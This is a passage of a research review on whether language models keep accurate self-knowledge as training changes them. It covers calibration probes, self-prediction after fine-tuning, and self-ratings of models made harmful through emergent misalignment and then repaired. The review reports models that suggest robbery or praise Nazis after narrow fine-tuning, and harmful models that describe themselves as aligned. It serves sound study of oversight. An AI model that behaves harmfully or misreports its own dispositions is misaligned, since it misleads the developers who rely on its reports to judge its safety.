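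Some evidence suggests that models have private information that their answers don't reveal. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, the other model's activations usually worked as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide any private signal. On the remaining questions, probes on a model's own activations did better by about 5% in every factual comparison. They had no such advantage in mathematics. The method is similar to a contrast set, except that it compares different models instead of versions of the same one.

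### Two signals in trained confidence

A model trained to predict its own accuracy can learn to do this in more than one way. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, each with an adapter and a probe, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 on topics held out of training, though some of the improvement may come from reading a probe instead of the model's words.

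The researchers then compared the trained estimates with how concentrated the model's answers were, which they call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities) / ln(number of options)

The entropy is the sum of −p ln(p) over the options, so consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

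For questions similar to the training data, the trained confidence estimates followed accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic and tested on a kind it had not practiced, its estimates correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. With medical questions, where the test topics were less like the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model gave high estimates for many questions that it consistently answered wrong. Across the ten models, estimates began to follow consistency early in training and did so on other subjects too, while their link to accuracy developed later and was largely limited to questions similar to those in training.

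Yax and colleagues compare the first signal to first-person knowledge, because the model is reading something about its own state. The second is more like what an outside observer could learn from the model's record on each topic. This suggests that when a model's knowledge changes, a reading of its current consistency should adjust by itself but miss confident mistakes, while a learned record of which topics it is good at should go out of date. The study didn't test this prediction, since it never changed what the models knew.

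### From pretraining checkpoints to an updated assistant

The persistent-calibration experiments differ from the usual idea of continual learning. Their checkpoints come from pretraining, before the models were turned into assistants, and successive ones are often hundreds of billions of tokens apart. These base models are poor at stating confidence when asked, so the results apply to self-consistency, adapters and outside judges, not to an assistant's ordinary self-reports. The questions have short factual answers. Even the oracle's advantage largely disappeared on the biomedical questions, so fitting an estimator to the current model helps mainly in the subjects the fitting covered.

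In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an ordinary update by fine-tuning seven Qwen and Llama models on facts. Before and after, they asked the models whether they could answer each question. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUC of the models' judgments fell in six. Most of the drops were small (0.016 to 0.042), but Qwen2.5-3B's AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely above chance. Some models denied knowing things they had just learned, while the larger Qwen models more often claimed knowledge they lacked.

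In a separate experiment on TriviaQA, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions it was trained on from 68% to 87%, while the AUC of its judgments about whether it could answer them fell from 0.702 to 0.458. On other TriviaQA questions, accuracy and AUC both fell. The model had lost most of its ability to tell which questions it could answer, including those it had just been trained on.

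Fu and colleagues easily repaired the loss by following the fact training with training on the judgments themselves. The AUC ended higher than in the original model in all seven cases, and most of the accuracy gain remained. Developers could repeat this after every update, but they would need new labels each time because the correct judgments change with the model. To make the training less dependent on one state of the model, Fu and colleagues also propose saving checkpoints while the model learns and training a single judgment adapter across them, much as Wang and colleagues did with pretraining checkpoints.

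Training a model to judge whether it knows an answer can also improve its judgments about facts the training didn't cover. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, then trained it on TriviaQA to say whether it knew an answer. Its judgments about the invented facts improved too. But the model learned those facts before the judgment training began, so the experiment doesn't show whether its judgments would reflect facts it learned afterwards.

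## Predicting one's own behavior after that behavior has changed

A model's self-predictions should change when its behavior does, just as its confidence should change when its knowledge does. Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training a model to predict its own behavior, then changing that behavior without further training on self-prediction. The predictions partly followed the new behavior, but this was a single, small update. Later work, especially by Blandfort and Pawar, suggests that training a model to predict itself teaches it very little about its general tendencies.

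### Training a model to predict itself

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model on hypothetical questions about properties of its own answers, such as what the second character would be. They asked for a property rather than the whole answer because a model can produce the whole answer by ignoring the hypothetical wording and responding to the prompt. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

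The training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. The comparison with a second model, trained on the same record of the first model's behavior, gave similar results whichever model's behavior was being predicted.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
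| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because in a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The trained models' predictions also reflected how likely the models were to give answers other than their most likely one, even though the training labels gave only that one. When Llama predicted the second character of an animal's name, training on its own behavior reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7. Training on another model's behavior reduced it only to 21.3.

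Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out the answer they would give and then identifying the property in question. This would explain why the models failed on properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story, which a network can't work out in a single step. It would also mean that changing the behavior changes the prediction, because both use the same computation, whereas a memorized record of old answers would become outdated.

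Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access to its own behavior. They reserve "introspection" for a stronger ability, in which the model represents its internal states as its own. A model can predict its behavior correctly after an update without this stronger ability.

### Changing the behavior but not the predictions

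For the follow-up, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among the examples. The fine-tuning also changed the model's answers to prompts outside the training set. For example, it might now continue a list of countries with "China" instead of "Somalia", so the correct prediction for the second character of its answer would change from "o" to "h".

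On prompts where the behavior had changed, the model's self-predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the old and new answers always differed in the predicted property, the other 43% of predictions matched neither. The predictions had therefore moved toward the new behavior, but most were still wrong.

The 14-point gap between the earlier 49.4% and the 35.4% may not reflect a loss of accuracy from the update, because the two figures cover different prompts. The 49.4% is an average over all the test prompts, while the 35.4% covers only those where the answer changed. Answers that a small update can change were probably less settled to begin with, and so harder to predict. For example, suppose a model correctly predicts 60% of its stable answers and 35% of its unstable ones, both before and after an update. If 60% of prompts have stable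 answers, its overall accuracy is 50%. Testing only the changed prompts would give 35%, which looks like a 15-point drop even though the model's accuracy stayed the same. A fair comparison would use the original model's accuracy on the same changed prompts.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more uniform and so easier to guess. The researchers controlled for this by balancing the test prompts so that always guessing the most common answer worked equally well before and after the update. GPT-4o's predictions still fitted its new behavior better than its old behavior. This is indirect evidence for introspection, because it holds only if an outsider trained on the same data could not have foreseen how GPT-4o's other answers would change.

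GPT-4 gave similar results, but the evidence from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was much less clear. GPT-3.5 had also beaten an outside model by only 0.8 points in the earlier comparison. Binder and colleagues suspect that it lacked the general ability to work out both an answer and one of that answer's properties in one step.

An appendix reports that the models lost their ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more than 1,000 examples to change the behavior. This matters more for continual learning than the main result does. In early tests, mixing self-prediction examples into the new data seemed to lessen the effect, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple. They give no figures for either observation. The self-prediction training itself used about 30,000 examples, so 1,000 is a small update, and the main result may apply only to the mildest kind of further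 training.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a similar success after a small update. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its answers with randomly chosen words. The model then became better at predicting its first or second word, although it had never trained on questions asking for such predictions. But it was allowed to output only the 50 words used in training. It could have succeeded by linking each question to its word, regardless of what it was asked about that question, so the result is weak evidence of access to its own behavior.

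### Disagreement about the advantage over outsiders

The advantage over an outside model doesn't appear on every task. When Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer after the user asked "Are you sure?", it was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same data to predict Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no advantage when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

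Two other studies did find that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models could learn to explain themselves more accurately than other models could learn to explain them. The paper acknowledges that this training changes the model, so strictly speaking, the trained model is explaining its earlier version.

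### Reports that keep up and reports that lag

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if, for example, a hint were removed from the question. All the training labels described the original model, while training gradually changed the model's behavior. With a penalty that limited this change, the trained model's explanations fitted its current behavior better than the behavior described in the labels. Where the two behaviors differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time for questions with hints and 63% of the time for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

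The explanations also reflected behavior changes caused by other data. The researchers added nonsense questions with made-up answers to the training, but no explanations of how the model would respond to them. The model still described its behavior on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time. Results were similar, though less striking, with more realistic data, including empathetic conversations that make models more likely to agree with users. But in all these experiments, the model was learning to explain itself while its behavior changed. The results suggest that developers could keep self-reports current by including old explanation examples in each update, but not that the reports would stay accurate without them.

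*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* gives an example of a model's self-reports lagging behind its behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, such as how much noise and price matter in a washing machine. They never trained it to describe these preferences. At intervals, they compared the preferences implied by the model's choices with the preferences it reported.

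After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports never caught up with the choices and ended up negatively correlated with them.

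The lag doesn't always occur. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, reports either improved together with choices or stayed poor, depending on the training settings. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate even at the early checkpoints, so the model probably had the information in a form it couldn't use in an immediate reply. If such lags are common, a developer who stops training as soon as the new behavior looks right could release a model that misdescribes it. All the training was for the same task, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after an unrelated update.

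### Self-descriptions that fit any AI assistant

A model's prediction of the second character of its answer has little practical use, since a developer can run the prompt and see. Predictions of its tendencies across many situations matter more, but the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested seemed to describe AI assistants in general rather than themselves.

Further controls led to the same conclusion. When models saw the exact test questions, a model's own predictions correlated 0.24 with its behavior, while the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated 0.35 with it. When the researchers compared every model's predictions with every model's behavior, the predictions correlated 0.27 with the behavior of the model that made them and 0.25 with the behavior of other models.

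Models showed no special insight into their own behavior when given a record of how they had behaved in the past. Their predictions of how they would behave in other situations had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behavior, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. In a separate comparison, models did no better with their own record than with another model's.

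These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing distinctive for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behavior was specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for accuracy in different academic subjects to about 0.97 for following company policies in simulated customer service. So on at least some tests, the models had a lot of individual behavior that they could have known about.

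After the researchers controlled for the average behavior of other models, the predictions of models that saw the exact questions had a correlation of 0.12 with their own behavior. This might reflect a little self-knowledge, or just information in the questions that the average didn't capture.

Before-and-after tests can mislead when a model's self-description is generic. Suppose a model describes how AI assistants usually behave, and further training makes its own behavior more typical. The description becomes more accurate, although the model has learned nothing about itself. Training that makes its behavior less typical makes the description less accurate without any loss of self-knowledge. To tell these cases apart from real gains and losses, researchers need to check whether the model has also become easier or harder for outsiders to predict.

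### The fixed-point problem

Blandfort and Pawar next tried to teach four models about their own tendencies. They measured how often each model answered "yes" to many kinds of yes-or-no questions about its views and behavior. In the training examples, the model saw a few questions of one kind and had to say how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes" to. The correct answer was its own measured rate.

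This training also changes how often the model says "yes". Let f(r) be the model's actual rate after it has learned to report a rate of r. The report is accurate only if f(r) = r, which makes r a fixed point of f. For example, suppose f(r) = 56 + 0.2r and the original model says "yes" 60% of the time. After training on the label 60, it says "yes" 68% of the time, so its report is 8 points too low. If the researchers start again from the original model and use 68 as the label, the new rate is 69.6% and the error is only 1.6 points. Repeating this brings the report closer to the fixed point at 70. But if a one-point change in the label moved the behavior by more than one point, the labels would not converge. Any unrelated update could also change f, so the labels would need correcting again.

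The researchers ran one round of this training and tested the models on 40 held-out categories of question. They measured what they call the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". The table shows the correlations between reported and measured gaps, and how much the gaps changed.

| Model | Reports and behavior before training | New reports and old behavior | New reports and new behavior | Change in behavior |
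|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 | 0.269 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.117 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.042 |

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that testing a model's reports against its old behavior overstates its self-knowledge. They add that Llama, whose behavior changed most, "partly describes the model it *used to be*". Their results support this conclusion for Qwen, whose reports fit its old behavior better than its new (0.949 against 0.851), but not for Llama. Llama's reports fit its new behavior much better than its old (0.934 against 0.736), even though all its labels came from the old behavior. Testing them against the old behavior would understate how well they match its current behavior. The researchers note that they measured Llama's new behavior on a smaller sample, so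 the true correlation may be higher.

The two correlations are closer together in models whose behavior changed less, which is almost inevitable because the old and new behavior are nearly the same in those models. This pattern doesn't mean that stable behavior makes reports accurate. DeepSeek's behavior changed least, but its new reports matched its new behavior less closely than any other model's did.

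The high correlation for Llama doesn't prove that its reports were correct, either. Correlation measures whether a model reports higher figures for the categories where its gap is larger, not whether the figures are right. If training raised every gap by 20 points and the reports stayed the same, the correlation would not change, but every report would be off by another 20 points.

It is unclear why Llama's reports fit behavior that it never learned to report. Llama may have some access to its current tendencies. Or learning to make the reports may have shifted its behavior toward those reports, since the same weights produce both. The training may also have made its behavior more typical and so easier to predict.

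Results on DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias, are evidence for this last effect. After training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.218. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Llama's also rose, by 0.126, so only 0.092 of the gain might be specific to Llama. For Gemma, the corresponding gain was 0.289. Training did not consistently improve results on tests of sycophancy or academic ability, so whatever the models learned about themselves was narrow.

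### Single answers and general tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training, using 30,000 questions about properties of single answers. The table compares the models' accuracy on such questions with how well their reports of their general tendencies matched their behavior, measured as an average correlation. The last column covers predictions made after seeing the exact test questions.

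| Model | Predicting single answers | Reporting tendencies | Reporting tendencies with test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

All four models became much better at predicting single answers, but their knowledge of their general tendencies barely changed. Training on rates also didn't consistently improve predictions made from the exact test questions. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training improves self-knowledge only at the level of detail it covers, which fits their view that no single run of a network computes a rate. The averages cover only a few evaluations, so small improvements could have been missed, but gains as large as those for single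 answers would have shown up.

This limits what we can conclude from the changed-behavior experiment. A model that simulates its answer to one prompt could still predict that answer correctly after an update, yet give an outdated or generic account of how often it gives in under pressure. A developer who checked only the single-answer predictions would not notice the faulty account.

### The missing test

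No published study appears to track how accurately a model introspects through a long series of unrelated fine-tunes, which would directly test what continual learning does to self-knowledge. The closest substitute is *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues collected 213 separately fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from a public website. They used 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks to measure whether each version had become more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. They then asked some of these models whether they had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same in various categories.

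Without special training, the models were right 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the model family and the test, compared with 33% for random guessing. A model that always gave the same answer could score this low if that answer was rarely correct, so the result suggests that the models didn't know how they had changed, rather than that they knew and reported the opposite.

Yoshida and colleagues also trained adapters to report such changes and tested them on fine-tuned models held out from training. In familiar categories, their best design was right 72.6% of the time for Qwen and 60.6% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 64.6% and 53.7%, so the adapters added only 7 or 8 points. Each fine-tune started from one of two original models, so the results don't show how errors might build up over successive updates. Reporting a change is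 also harder than ordinary self-prediction, because it requires information about the model's past behavior as well as its current behavior.

For a direct test, researchers could train a model once to predict itself, then fine-tune it on a series of unrelated tasks. After each task, they would measure its behavior and compare its predictions with those of an outside model trained on the same original record of its behavior, testing single answers and general tendencies separately. They should also vary the size of the updates, since Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction still worked after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples but failed with more. Their fine-tuning data came from another company's model, so it is unclear whether the amount of training or the unfamiliar answers caused the failure.

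## Self-ratings of models made harmful and then repaired

One experiment comes close to the missing test, though it used two updates instead of a long series. Researchers fine-tuned models until they behaved harmfully, repaired them with more fine-tuning, and asked them at each stage how harmful they were. The models were never trained to describe themselves, but they rated themselves as more harmful after the first update and less harmful after the repair, in line with their behavior. Whether this shows self-knowledge depends on what caused the ratings to change.

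### Narrow training with broad effects

The experiment combines two findings that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. The first is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave broadly. In the original case, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The user had not asked for anything illegal, so this goes beyond weakened refusals.

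The second finding is that models can describe behaviors they learned only from examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated one of the original tests in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to choose a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. The training data included no questions about the model's preferences. When the researchers later asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, it consistently described itself as risk-seeking.

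### Three measures of harm

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked whether models can also report emergent misalignment and its repair. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They trained one version of each model on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then retrained the trivia models on the same questions with correct answers and the code models on secure code.

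To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke responses such as stereotypes, insults and harmful advice. The model answered each prompt ten times, another copy of GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only the most harmful answer counted. The researchers then rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 1, so an average of 3.84 becomes (3.84 − 1) / 4 = 0.71.

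In the test of intentions, the model chose between two courses of action in hypothetical situations, and its score was the share of harmful choices. One question was about harm as a possible side effect of the model's actions. The model could say it would prefer to avoid the harm, or to accept it if that served its goals.

The self-rating averages scores from four formats. In the first three, the model called itself "harmless" or "harmful", placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how well statements such as "I regard myself as harmless rather than harmful" described it. In the fourth, the instructions said that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers recorded which language the model used. The misaligned trivia models rated themselves most harmful when they had to choose between "harmless" and "harmful", and least harmful when they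 had to give a number.

The table shows the scores of the trivia models before fine-tuning, after the wrong answers and after the corrected ones.

| Model | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.95 → 0.23 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.00 → 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
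| Average | 0.07 → 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.00 → 0.92 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.62 → 0.14 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code had weaker effects. Average harmfulness rose to 0.39 and fell to 0.24 after the repair, while the average self-rating rose to 0.36 and fell to 0.23. Across all 15 models (three originals, six misaligned and six repaired), self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get informative signals about a model's safety by asking the model, though they warn against relying on its answers alone.

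### Self-ratings recovered further than behavior

In the full model, the repair reversed most of the change in both behavior and self-rating. In the smaller trivia models, the self-ratings recovered much more than the behavior. Nano's harmfulness went only 20% of the way back to its original level, while its self-rating went about 80%. For mini, the figures were 15% and 56%.

This kind of error is especially bad for a warning system, because a developer is most likely to ask for a self-rating when checking whether a repair has worked. If the developer investigated only models that rated themselves above 0.30, they would catch all three misaligned trivia models but miss the repaired nano model, which was still about as harmful as the misaligned mini model. They would also miss the mini model trained on insecure code, which had a harmfulness of 0.56 but rated itself at 0.24. After the repair,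 that model's harmfulness fell to 0.32 but its self-rating rose to 0.31, so the developer would investigate it only after it had improved.

Comparing each self-rating with that of the original model would work better. All the misaligned models rated themselves well above their originals, and so did the repaired mini models. But a higher rating shows only that something has changed, and the size of the increase doesn't reliably indicate how much harm remains. In the published averages, the rank correlation is about 0.8 among the six misaligned models but only about 0.4 among the six repaired ones. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the overall correlation of 0.79 is little evidence about the repaired models, which are the ones a developer would consider releasing.

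Part of the gap may come from the scoring. If a repair lowers a model's chance of giving a harmful answer from 50% to 10%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries falls only from 99.9% to 65%. A self-rating that accurately described the model's typical answer would therefore recover much more than a score based on its worst answer. The worst answers still matter to a developer whose model will answer millions of questions.

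The harmfulness test also measures both emergent misalignment and weakened refusals, without separating them. Some of its prompts are direct requests for harmful help, such as how to forge a university diploma, so a model can score badly just by complying. Retraining on correct trivia doesn't train a model to refuse, and fine-tuning on harmless data can itself weaken refusals. The repaired nano model chose the harmful option in only 3% of the hypothetical situations, which is consistent with it no longer having a malicious character but still answering requests it should have refused. Training the original models on correct trivia alone would test this, but Vaugrante and colleagues report no such control.

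A model that seems repaired can also still give misaligned answers to some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. It seemed almost completely aligned on standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that instruction. When they instead mixed the two kinds of data in one round of training, with 20% insecure code, the rate was below 0.4% on standard questions and 22.3% with the coding format. A self-rating from an ordinary conversation could therefore be accurate for that setting but badly wrong for prompts that resemble the harmful training data.

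### Access to dispositions or a change of character

The simplest explanation for the self-ratings is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays, and the model then answers every question as that character, including questions about itself. A model shifted toward playing a villain would call itself harmful because villains in its training text do, and it would not need to examine its own tendencies to do so.

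Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for such a character. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into separate features, to find what had changed in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The most influential feature responds, in ordinary text, to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. When they trained a reasoning model with rewards for insecure code, references to a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. Training on only 120 examples of secure code reversed the shift, reducing misaligned answers on their test to 0.1%.

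If a single change of character shifts both a model's behavior and its self-ratings, the ratings can be accurate without being introspective. They would still count as self-knowledge in the broad sense, but a stranger who read a few of the model's answers could give the same rating. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that models may simply have learned to call themselves misaligned. They did not check whether an outside model could predict the ratings equally well, the kind of control that Blandfort and Pawar used to detect generic self-descriptions.

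*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained models to describe what fine-tuning had taught them. In three cases where narrow training data had caused broad misalignment, the reports mostly described the broad behavior rather than the training examples. Tests on checkpoints from different points in training showed that the reports depended on the state of the model, not just on which dataset it had seen. This rules out simple recall of the data as the explanation, but a gradual change of character would produce the same pattern.

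### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Both explanations predict that a model that has become broadly harmful will describe itself as harmful. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that this prediction often fails. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, and asked which it resembled more.

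| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Prompts with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were among the most harmful of the six, yet they chose the aligned description every time. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but less extreme mismatch between behavior and self-description. A model with reliable access to its own dispositions should not make this mistake. A single villainous character cannot explain it either, unless that character also lies about itself. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior without much affecting those behind self-description. They do not know which property of the data causes this.

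Even the models that correctly called themselves misaligned seem to have been following a stereotype. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind, safe or harmful, and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was safe. The model trained on insecure code picked 97% of its safe answers and only 14% of its very harmful ones. A model that recognized its own answers would have done well on both kinds, but the first model mostly chose the harmful option and the second mostly chose the safe one, regardless of which it had written.

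The self-ratings showed a change that the forced choice between two descriptions did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three models that called themselves aligned rated their misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. A developer who compared the ratings before and after fine-tuning would have noticed the change.

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for one direction in the activations that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separates self-ratings as misaligned from self-ratings as aligned. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. This is only weak evidence that behavior and self-description can change separately, because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the researchers measured these two on different tasks.

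A rival account is that harmful fine-tuning breaks up the model's usual character without giving it a coherent new one. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. In nearly every case, the models' ability to pick their own summary of a news article from a pair also fell to about chance. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift toward harmful characters from a loss of the ability to keep characters apart, and proposes experiments to test whether one can happen without the other.

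GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception in Tagade and colleagues' study. It still identified itself correctly but could no longer recognize its own summaries. When told to respond as a Python string, it also gave unstable answers about its identity. A similar instruction brought out misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues' models, so similar cues can disturb both behavior and self-description. A developer who asked this model one ordinary question about its identity would have found nothing wrong.

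### Compression that models do not report

If self-ratings change because the model's character changes, then a modification that doesn't change its character shouldn't change its self-reports either. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) studied such a modification in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, named after a neurological condition in which patients do not notice their own impairments. They compressed four open models by quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number.

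The researchers asked the compressed models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits their weights used. Models with 8-bit weights answered much like the uncompressed ones. Some 4-bit models answered differently, but the changes depended on the model and the compression method and probably came from a general loss of ability. Showing the models text they had written did not consistently help.

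The models' responses showed almost no sign of compression. A classifier correctly identified whether a response came from a 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit model less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the compression could be detected almost perfectly from the models' activations, starting at the first compressed layer. The information was inside the network but did not affect its answer, as happens with harmful requests after refusals weaken.

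Izawa and colleagues then trained one adapter to report the number of bits across all three versions of a model. It soon did so perfectly, even when the questions had new wording. But it failed on models compressed by other methods, and usually failed even when the researchers changed only one setting of the same method. The adapter had learned to label particular patterns in the activations, not to recognize compression.

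The contrast with emergent misalignment favors the character explanation, because training text contains many harmful people describing themselves but few speakers who sound like an 8-bit network. But the two cases differ in other ways. The questions in the compression study were about a technical fact, while those in the misalignment studies were about behavior. Compression to 8 bits also barely changes what a model writes, so a model could have accurate self-knowledge of its tendencies and still have little change to report.

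Models can detect some disturbances to their activations that carry no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of eight models during a single sentence, either by adding random noise or by dropout, which sets some of the values to zero. All eight could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could compare it with undisturbed sentences in the same conversation, whereas a compressed model has no record of its activations before compression. Comparison also helped models recognize text from compressed models. After training, Izawa and colleagues' models identified the 4-bit response more than 85% of the time when they saw it beside the 16-bit and 8-bit ones, but they could hardly judge a response on its own.

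Fine-tuning, like compression, affects every conversation a model has. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorize a reference pattern from its unmodified state, so that it can detect departures from that pattern. This might work for compression, where the original model stays fixed. But under continual learning, each approved update would make the reference out of date, and the model would have to learn a new one.

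## Detecting implanted concepts at successive stages of training

Post-training can also add to a model's self-knowledge. The main evidence comes from concept injection, Lindsey's test of whether a model can detect a concept that researchers have added to its activations. In one open model, the ability to pass this test first appeared after preference training, although the model was not directly trained to do this.

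### How concept injection works

To isolate the pattern for "dust", Lindsey took a model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the resulting vector v to the activations h at one layer:

disturbed activations = h + α × v

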